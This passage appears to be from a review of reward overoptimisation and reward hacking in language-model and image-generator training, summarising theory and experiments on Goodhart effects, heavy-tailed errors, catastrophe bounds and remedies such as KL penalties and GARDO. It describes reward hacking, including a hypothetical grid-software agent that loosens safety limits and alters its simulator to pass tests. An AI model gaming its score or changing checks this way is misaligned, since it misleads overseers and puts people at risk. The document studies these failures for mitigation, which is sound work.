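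GPT-4's labels differed from people's mainly in their consistency. The chance that a new label contradicted the majority of three was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for people. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, real quality again declined with further training. Random flips alone also seemed to produce the decline. Inconsistent labels probably make the reward model less accurate, so it fails sooner under optimisation. Experiments with consistent labels may therefore show quality peaking later than it would with human labels. Inconsistency is not the only cause of the decline, because the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell.

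GPT-4's cleaner labels did not make up for the difference between its preferences and people's. When human judges compared the final models, the PPO policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, despite the labels' inconsistency, and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. The policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, slightly less than the 44% for the model before any reward training.

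## Under what conditions does an imperfect score do harm?

Every reward model makes errors, yet training against one usually improves outputs at first, as the measured curves show. Whether the improvement later reverses depends on which outputs have the errors and how large the errors are. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out exactly. A prompt has three possible answers:

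| | Probability under the reference model | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flawed answer | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a weighted average, 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature that the flawed answer has in abundance. It ranks the two common answers correctly, but puts the flawed answer slightly above the good one. The exponential formula for the ideal policy then gives these results:

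| λ | Good | Mediocre | Flawed | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, because the score gap between mediocre and good answers is seven times the gap between good and flawed ones. Quality peaks at about λ = 29. By then almost no mediocre answers are left, so more pressure mainly replaces good answers with flawed ones. Beyond about λ = 121, the policy is worse than it was before training. (These values of λ are large only because the scores are so close together. Multiplying every score by 10 would give the same results at a tenth of the pressure.) Between λ = 30 and λ = 200, the average score rises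 by 0.014, which would look like slight further progress, while quality falls by 0.31.

The turning point follows from a general rule. The covariance result on sycophancy describes the first small step of training, and the same relationship holds at every later step if the covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs:

rate of change of average V with λ = Cov(V, U)

In Gans's example, the covariance changes from positive to negative at about λ = 29. So a score begins to do harm once the policy's current higher-scoring outputs tend to be worse than its lower-scoring ones.

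With some scores, optimization lowers quality from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares two faulty scores for the same five answers. Half of the reference model's answers are worthless, and their average quality is 0.31. The first score overrates two rare answers that together make up 4% of the output. Quality rises to 0.67 under this score, then drops to 0.40 at λ = 20. The second score gives the common worthless answer 0.90, just above the best answer's 0.85. Quality falls immediately, to 0.20 at λ = 5 and 0.09 at λ = 20. The second error does more damage but is easier to find, because anyone who reads a few ordinary samples will see a worthless answer with a high score.

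Distance from the reference model is therefore an unreliable guide to harm. In another of Wahi's examples, three answers are equally likely and equally good, but the score overrates the second by 1. A policy that shifts heavily towards the first answer has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the reference model, and the score overrates its outputs by 0.15 on average. A policy that shifts slightly towards the second has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, but the score overrates its outputs by 0.40 on average.

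### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. In a regressional effect, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the basketball example. In an extremal effect, selection reaches outputs where the old relationship no longer holds, such as Gans's flawed answer. In a causal effect, intervening on the proxy breaks the relationship, as when a policy pads its answers. In an adversarial effect, an agent with different goals breaks the relationship, as a model would if it worked out how it was being scored and exploited this for its own ends. The four kinds often occur together.

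Regressional effects are the mildest, and a short calculation shows why. Let the score be U = V + X, where the error X is independent of true quality V and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Define

k = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

Because V and X are independent, the covariance of V with U is Var(V), which equals k times the variance of U. The remainder V − kU therefore has zero covariance with U. For variables that are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means independence, so learning U reveals nothing about the remainder, which averages zero. Hence

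E[V | U = u] = k·u

If the errors vary as much as quality does, k is 1/2, and answers that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. But because k is always positive, a higher average score still means higher average quality, as long as optimisation selects outputs by their score alone. Noise of this kind makes quality rise less than the score but can't make it fall, so the falling gold scores in the experiments must have another cause.

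Under the exponential formula, average quality rises by λ·Var(V), regardless of the noise. Noise increases the KL divergence required for that gain, which is λ²(Var(V) + Var(X))/2.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by shrinking each score towards the average. This gives a more accurate estimate of the final answer's quality. But if every score shrinks by the same factor, their order stays the same and best-of-n still chooses the same answers. Shrinking changes the choice only if some scores are known to be noisier than others.

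*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. Wahi reports a case from a system in use that fits the weak version. An automatic change to a prompt adopted the vocabulary that a language-model judge favoured, which raised the judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

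### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the tail of the score distribution affects training with a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, as it does for wealth and financial returns but not for heights. The paper proves that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score you choose, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like.

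The policy in the proof behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose a reference output has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, and the aim is to raise the average score by at least 10. The policy could produce outputs that score above 1,000 about 1% of the time. The reference model does so once in a billion outputs, so the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. The policy could instead produce outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 times, which gives a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. These outputs are rarer under the reference model, but the policy produces them so seldom that the divergence is smaller.

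This trick fails with a light tail. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), both versions cost about 10 nats, because the improbability of the outputs, measured in nats, grows as fast as their required frequency shrinks.

The policy in the proof is almost identical to the reference model, so its true quality is almost identical too, provided that true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they define the term to mean only that the policy ends up no better than before training. They also modelled optimisation as keeping only outputs that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold, and found that heavy-tailed errors again bring average quality back to its starting level.

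The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. With a fixed penalty weight, training might instead let the KL divergence grow, and quality could rise. Kwa and colleagues think the bad result is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold KL at a target. Once a few outputs with enormous scores supply most of the average, the policy can free up KL by letting ordinary answers get worse, and its average score falls only slightly.

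Errors that stay within fixed limits can't produce this effect. If the largest and smallest errors differ by M, Wahi shows that training can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). For M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the maximum change is 0.1. At 2 nats it is 1, which is the most the average could change anyway, and RLHF often exceeds 2 nats.

### Why independent errors are harmless

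The remaining question about light-tailed errors is whether they depend on quality. The exponential formula multiplies the probability of getting an output of quality v by

exp(λv) × (average of exp(λX) among outputs of quality v)

The first factor is what training on the true reward would give. If errors are independent of quality, the second factor is the same for every v and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The policy then has the same distribution of quality as it would with a perfect score at the same λ. Kwa and colleagues proved that, as a consequence, average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality has no upper limit and errors are independent and light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, the second factor is infinite for any positive λ, so the argument fails.

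Gans derives a similar second factor for a score that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. In the three-answer example, the score underrates the good answer by 0.28 and the mediocre one by 0.12, and overrates the flawed one by 0.24. The error, measured as score minus true quality, rises as quality falls, so the second factor works against the first.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

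Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A heavy tail would allow a large gain in score for little divergence. However, the search covered only a minute part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and both reward models date from before 2025. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

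Quality should never fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. An output may get an unusually large error because it has features that people dislike. The biases towards padding, invented detail and flattery described earlier fit this explanation.

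A reward model that is correct on average at every level of quality would still not be safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve. The score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of average it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then nearly all go to lucky middling answers. However strict the selection becomes, average quality stalls instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but selection also favours the better answers within the middling range, which makes the limit 1.)

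### Proxies that no policy can exploit

A proxy can also be judged by whether it is safe for any policy, without assumptions about its errors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that leaving some considerations out of the reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually fails to produce such a proxy. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases. According to the restatement in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), these are the cases where one of the rewards treats all policies alike or the two rank all policies in the same order.

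Even a score that ranks all answers correctly can be hackable in this sense. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. One policy gives the best answer 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time, so its average score and average quality are both 0.8. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the average score to 0.9 but lowers the average quality to 0.5.

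The result is less discouraging when a developer is only choosing among a few trained policies, because errors in the score may be too small to change their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of the theorem for this case. For any finite set of policies that meets a mild technical condition, every reward can be paired with a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward so that the pair is unhackable. But training a neural network adjusts probabilities continuously, so the finite case describes the choice between checkpoints better than it describes training.

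The definition is also strict, because it counts any pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. In the example with three correctly ranked answers, the exponential formula never lowers quality, whatever policy it starts from, because the covariance of score and quality can't be negative when both put the answers in the same order. A developer would have good reason to use that score, even though the definition counts it as hackable.

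Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of a hackable proxy that captures realistic cases, since nearly all proxies for complex tasks are wrong in some cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition as two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, which makes the proxy reasonable to optimise. Second, the policy that maximises the proxy must have a lower true reward than the reference policy.

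Gans's score meets both parts. Its correlation with quality is 0.88 under the reference model, yet maximising it lowers quality from 0.743 to 0.4. A higher correlation would not have prevented this. If the flawed answer's probability were one in 10,000 instead of one in 50, the correlation would be above 0.999 and the final quality would still be 0.4. The flawed answer would overtake the good one at about λ = 426 instead of 160, so making it 200 times rarer would allow less than three times as much optimisation before that happens.

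Under this definition, reward hacking occurs only if a policy is worse than the reference policy, which sets a low bar for success. In Gans's example, a developer who trained until quality had fallen from 0.862 to 0.75 would have lost most of the benefit without reward hacking in this sense. The definition also applies only to the proxy's optimum, so it doesn't show how much training is safe.

### When a capable optimiser causes a catastrophe

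A model that ends up worse than the reference model may only give bland or padded answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimising an imperfect score leads to something much worse. It focuses on consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how an agent brings them about. In the paper's model, the developer fixes a score for outcomes, and the agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected score.

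Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what people want. The first also knows nothing about its environment, so it mostly achieves nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary score, and may rearrange everything to suit that score. Its competence makes it far more dangerous. They set a safety threshold between the values of the two outcomes and call any outcome below it catastrophic.

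Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's wishes that a score must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring about that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first coin's chance of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is close to the value of maximising an arbitrary score.

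The division by p arises because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible. In the paper's simplified version, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To be safe, the score must therefore rank a safe outcome highest in most groups, and each of those outcomes takes some information to specify.

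If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary value is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the score would have to contain about 4 billion bits of information about people's wishes. One comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so at least 4 billion comparisons would be needed, far more than InstructGPT's developers collected. Marklund and colleagues' estimates for a coding agent are much larger. Specifying one detailed outcome might take terabytes, and a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

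A hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid illustrates the danger. Its score depends on the number of outages and on the results of periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The developer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

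The theorem's conditions fit an agent that acts over a long period much better than a chatbot that writes one answer, so the theorem is less relevant to the chatbot.

| Condition | Chatbot that writes one answer | Agent that acts over long periods |
|---|---|---|
| The score is fixed before the agent learns about its environment | Often true within a training run, though developers can replace the reward model between runs | True unless people keep correcting the score as the agent works |
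| The score depends only on outcomes | Doubtful, since the reward model reads the answer and not its effects | True if the score counts results such as outages |
| The agent finds the highest-scoring policy | False, since training stops well short of the optimum | Not literally true, but closer to true as capability grows |
| Maximising an arbitrary score is far worse than doing nothing | Mostly false, since a user can ignore gibberish | True if the agent controls something valuable |
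| Every outcome is unlikely to be attainable | False, since the model can write any text | Plausible for exact outcomes, doubtful for broad kinds of outcome |
| The value of one outcome reveals nothing about another's | False, since paraphrases are about equally good | False, but a second theorem relaxes it |
| What people want is unrelated to what is attainable | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Attainability makes the largest difference. If the outcome is just the text of an answer, a chatbot can produce any outcome, so p is 1 and the required information in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 4. The theorem's requirement is then almost trivial. A chatbot can still become sycophantic or misleading, and it can affect many people, but those harms come from the ordinary errors already described.

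The long-running agent is a harder case, and the dispute is about how well people's values generalise. In their second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow equally good outcomes to be grouped, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That may be true of exact trajectories of every log and prompt. But "the grid keeps running much as it does now" is also a group of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about some member of it. If a score can reliably identify that group, p is close to 1 and the bound nearly disappears. The danger then depends on whether the score can distinguish a grid that is running safely from one that only looks safe, which the theorem doesn't address.

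The last condition is questionable for a similar reason. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers point out that the present state of the world carries information about human preferences. People have long worked to improve the world, and evolution adapted them to it, so that the air, for example, contains the oxygen they need. If what exists, and so what an agent could preserve, is already related to what people want, treating the two as unrelated makes the problem look harder than it is.

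The later paper also measures how bad a result is. It compares two values: the baseline value, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. For a degree η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than

η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In the paper's small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance has to drop to 3.9 to be catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, which is far from catastrophic. In the video game Minecraft, a random arrangement of blocks would wipe out a city that a player had spent a long time building. This is much worse than doing nothing, but better than what a malicious agent could do, such as building the city the player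 would hate most.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information a score can carry, some score and some positive λ give a better expected result than an uninformed agent, as long as the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. In the three-answer example, too, quality is above its starting level at any λ up to about 121. But the law shows only that a suitable score and λ exist, and finding them takes some independent evidence of true quality.

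Present systems differ from the agent the theorem describes, which maximises its score in the world. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with its weights frozen, so it is no longer being optimised. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a frozen model might still behave as if it were trying to maximise such a score.

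## What goes wrong when image generators are trained on preference scores?

Image generators trained on a preference score fail in many of the same ways as language models, but people can often see the failure at a glance.

### Two ways to train on a score

Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise step by step. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, in which developers mix pictures with noise in varying proportions and train the model to predict the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a picture, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in a few dozen steps.

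*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step of generating a picture as a decision and scores only the finished picture. The probability of a whole picture is intractable, but the probability of a single step is easy to calculate because each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve around the model's prediction. The paper's algorithm, DDPO, makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable.

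GRPO needs randomness during generation, which flow models lack because the starting noise fixes the final picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supplies it by adding noise at every step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. It also made training more than four times faster, without lowering the final reward, by generating rougher training pictures in 10 steps instead of 40.

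The second approach follows the score's gradient back through the denoising steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that going back through only the last few steps worked better than going back through all 50, probably because gradients explode over long chains. Their method, DRaFT, raised a standard aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

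DDPO learns from one number per picture, whereas the gradient of the score gives a direction of change for each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. Some of those changes raise the score without improving the picture. Clark and colleagues gave a generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the image a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

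*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. The hypothesis is plausible, but a faster method would reach a score's flaws sooner anyway, so a fair test would compare pictures from gradient methods and reinforcement learning at the same score. Reinforcement learning can also exploit scores that have no gradient, such as the output of a program that counts objects.

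### Image preference models

Most image preference models learn from pairs of images made for the same prompt, much as text reward models learn from pairs of answers. The older ones build on CLIP or BLIP, networks pretrained on captioned images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and compares its dataset with earlier ones.

| Preference model | Underlying network | Comparisons | Who chose |
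|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | Annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | Users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | Annotators |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users |

HPSv3 predicts a range for each score instead of a single value, to allow for uncertain labels. It agrees with people on 72.8% of PickScore's test pairs, 85.4% of HPSv2's and 76.9% of its own. These figures may overstate how useful it is in training. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair outside the Midjourney data, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. Reinforcement learning compares images that one generator made for the same prompt, and many of these are too similar for annotators to agree so strongly.

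The HPSv3 data also include about 58,000 real photographs as examples of very good pictures. The researchers took the top 10% in each category according to an older aesthetic predictor, so HPSv3 may have inherited that predictor's biases.

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary pairs of images can still score specific kinds of pairs badly. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which people had labelled one picture as free of visible defects and the other as defective. HPS gave the clean picture a higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in about two-thirds. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings and ignores the prompt, gave the defective picture a higher score in 58% of pairs.

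### Near-identical pictures

Clark and colleagues trained a generator on the LAION aesthetic score, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, then became almost identical. A preference score is calculated for each picture separately, so ten copies of the best picture score as well as ten different ones. Under strong optimisation, the exponential formula assigns nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring pictures.

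Language models do this too, as the story-writing experiment showed. The loss may matter more for pictures, because users often want several versions to choose from. Midjourney, for instance, offers four pictures per prompt.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training did not help. Adding a reward for differences between pictures increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made some pictures look overly stylised.

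This collapse may not show up in other quality scores. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty, different starting noise produced nearly the same picture in the same style. Yet the average ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.24, and DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, rose slightly. With a KL penalty, the generator's pictures stayed varied, and its PickScore was only slightly lower (23.31 instead of 23.41).

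### Garish colours and lost realism

When Black and colleagues trained an image generator on the LAION aesthetic score, its output changed from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in the score predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the predictor had learned to associate beauty with art. Clark and colleagues found that HPSv2 encouraged colourful, less photographic pictures. A model they trained on several scores together sometimes added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

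*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when FLUX.1-dev was trained on scores from two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated and their quality began to collapse around step 160, even as the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually grew unnaturally dark.

Colour and darkness are particular to pictures, but the mechanism resembles the one that makes language models pad their answers.

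Checking the result with a second preference model may not reveal the problem. After training on HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev scored higher on ImageReward, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor. But its score on UniGenBench, which tests whether pictures match detailed prompts, fell from 61.30 to 58.77, and its score for following a requested style fell from 83.90 to 75.20. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the pictures for UniGenBench, and its judgments matched those of the majority of five people on 83% of 400 checks.

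In Clark and colleagues' experiments, little of the gain on one preference model carried over to another. Training on HPSv2 raised the generator's average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth as much. Some of the difference may come from real disagreement between the two groups of people who supplied the comparisons, rather than from reward hacking.

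### Distorted objects and written numbers

Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head in pictures from Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures from tokens rather than by denoising. Similar defects appeared whether they trained on HPS, an object detector, a model that checks pictures against prompts, or HPS and the detector together. In over 70% of the pairs in the defect test, the detector and the prompt checker gave both pictures the same score, so they offered little incentive to draw objects correctly. The defects come from the medium in that they are errors of geometry, but their appearance in a token-based generator shows that denoising is not the cause.

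Black and colleagues trained a generator to draw a requested number of animals. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The generator learned to write text resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture of eight turtles had "sixx ttutttas" written above it.

The trick works only because LLaVA reads text in pictures and that text affects its count. It is otherwise much like the simulated robot's trick with the camera. LLaVA was not a preference model, so this case shows a danger of automatic scorers in general.

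### Penalties that protect image quality

Liu and colleagues measured how a KL penalty affects image quality. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for drawing the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, as measured by an object detector. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of these skills, rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. On a separate set of prompts, the DeQA quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it.

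This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. A likely reason is that many pictures, good and bad, can satisfy an object detector, so the penalty can favour those that the original generator might have made without lowering the detector's reward. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty lengthened training and that reward hacking still occurred occasionally on certain prompts.

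*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduced this delay by penalising only about 10% of the pictures. The method ranks each picture within its batch by the training score and by two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on the training score but only 20% and 30% on the others, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.70. The pictures with the highest suspicion scores receive the penalty.

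GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back. To preserve diversity, it gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others made for the same prompt. The table shows the results after 2,000 steps of training on the GenEval task. Diversity is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, measured by an image-recognition network.

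| | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

HPSv3 is the fairest check here because GARDO uses ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor to choose what to penalise. By that measure, GARDO avoided most of the damage but still left the pictures slightly worse than before training, while the ordinary penalty slightly improved them. GARDO's advantage is that it learned the task as fast as training without a penalty.

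Replacing the reference model also removes the fixed limit on how far the generator can move from its original state. On a second task, writing legible text in pictures, GARDO's HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400. The decline is small, but it suggests the method may slow the damage without stopping it.

A strong penalty can also prevent a generator from learning something new. He and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts that asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised accuracy to 9% with a strong penalty on every picture, 28% without a penalty, and 38% with GARDO.

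### Pairwise rewards

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking partly to how GRPO handles similar scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four pictures score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, their adjusted scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same result, so a meaningless difference can affect training as much as a large one.

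Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in a group. Each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With FLUX.1-dev, they obtained these results:

| Training reward | UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 |

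Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores. That can't be the full explanation, because Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels the larger spread. The four pictures above would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their adjusted rewards would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven others with similar scores gets an adjusted score of about 2.6. With win rates, it gets about 1.5 if the other seven also have a clear order. Training therefore pushes the generator less strongly toward a picture that triggers a large error in the scorer.

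Switching from UnifiedReward scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards darker pictures but added only 0.7 points on the benchmark. The other 5.1 points came with the change to a model that compares pictures directly. The evidence therefore supports using win rates to stabilise training, but most of the measured improvement in following prompts probably comes from the better judging model.

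He and colleagues tested the problem with similar scores more directly by leaving out the division. On the GenEval task without a KL penalty, this raised the final HPSv3 score only from 6.73 to 6.91, far below the original 9.70. However, they used a rule-based reward for training, and the problem may be worse with preference scores because these often differ very little between similar pictures.

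Direct comparisons take longer, but the delay is manageable. For groups of eight pictures, calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. The method also tolerated errors fairly well. When Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the comparisons, the benchmark score was still 67.92.

### Scoring visible defects

Hong and colleagues added an extra reward to catch the distorted objects that preference scores miss. They gave an existing vision-language model about 200 example pictures, with and without defects, and automatically refined its instructions on what to look for. The reward, called ArtifactReward, is the probability the model assigns to a picture having no defects. It scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the test pairs.

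Training on HPS alone raised Janus-Pro's average scores on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism and from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetics, despite the bent rackets and extra limbs. Adding ArtifactReward to the training raised realism further, to 0.58, but lowered aesthetics to 0.55. ArtifactReward still scored the defective picture higher in 39 of the 202 test pairs, so longer training might produce defects that it misses.

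The evidence for all these remedies comes mainly from automatic scores and researchers' inspection of sample pictures. AlpacaFarm had people rate text from successive stages of training. Doing the same with pictures would show more reliably when quality begins to fall and whether a remedy prevents it.

### Work in 2026

Clark and colleagues found a simple way to reduce the effects of DRaFT. They trained a small set of added weights and then scaled those weights down, which moved the generator partway back to its original state. When they tested whether gains on HPSv2 carried over to PickScore, this worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that early stopping halts training before the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

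*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) modifies the gradient by smoothing the reward model, so that small changes to the picture or to the reward model's weights affect the score less. This should make it harder to raise the score through changes that people can't see. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards at intermediate denoising steps so that training depends less on the final score. It offers sample pictures as evidence that this reduces reward hacking, but describes the problem as unresolved in diffusion models.

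Video generators must also meet further requirements, such as smooth and physically plausible motion. Liu and colleagues expect that simple object trackers could be used to reward some of this, but that video will need better reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites SoliReward, an attempt to make video reward models less vulnerable to hacking and labelling errors. Video also takes far more computation than still pictures, and He and colleagues leave open whether GARDO, which must run extra reward models during training, would be practical for it.

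## Can optimisation be restrained, or the reward model made harder to exploit?

Developers can limit how hard they optimise a flawed reward model's score, or they can try to fix the flaws. Limiting optimisation reduces the damage from any kind of error, but it also holds back real improvement, because good and bad outputs can get the same high score. Repairing the reward model avoids that drawback, but it only fixes errors that somebody can detect.

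### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty mainly limits errors on outputs that the reference model rarely produces, since making a rare output common takes a lot of KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty improved quality no more than stopping early did, but a very weak penalty is still risky. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raising the penalty's weight β from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO training lowered the policy's proxy reward and raised its win rate. However, in the gold-model experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, preventing a decline with a single reward model took a weight of 0.2, and the policy then gained much less.

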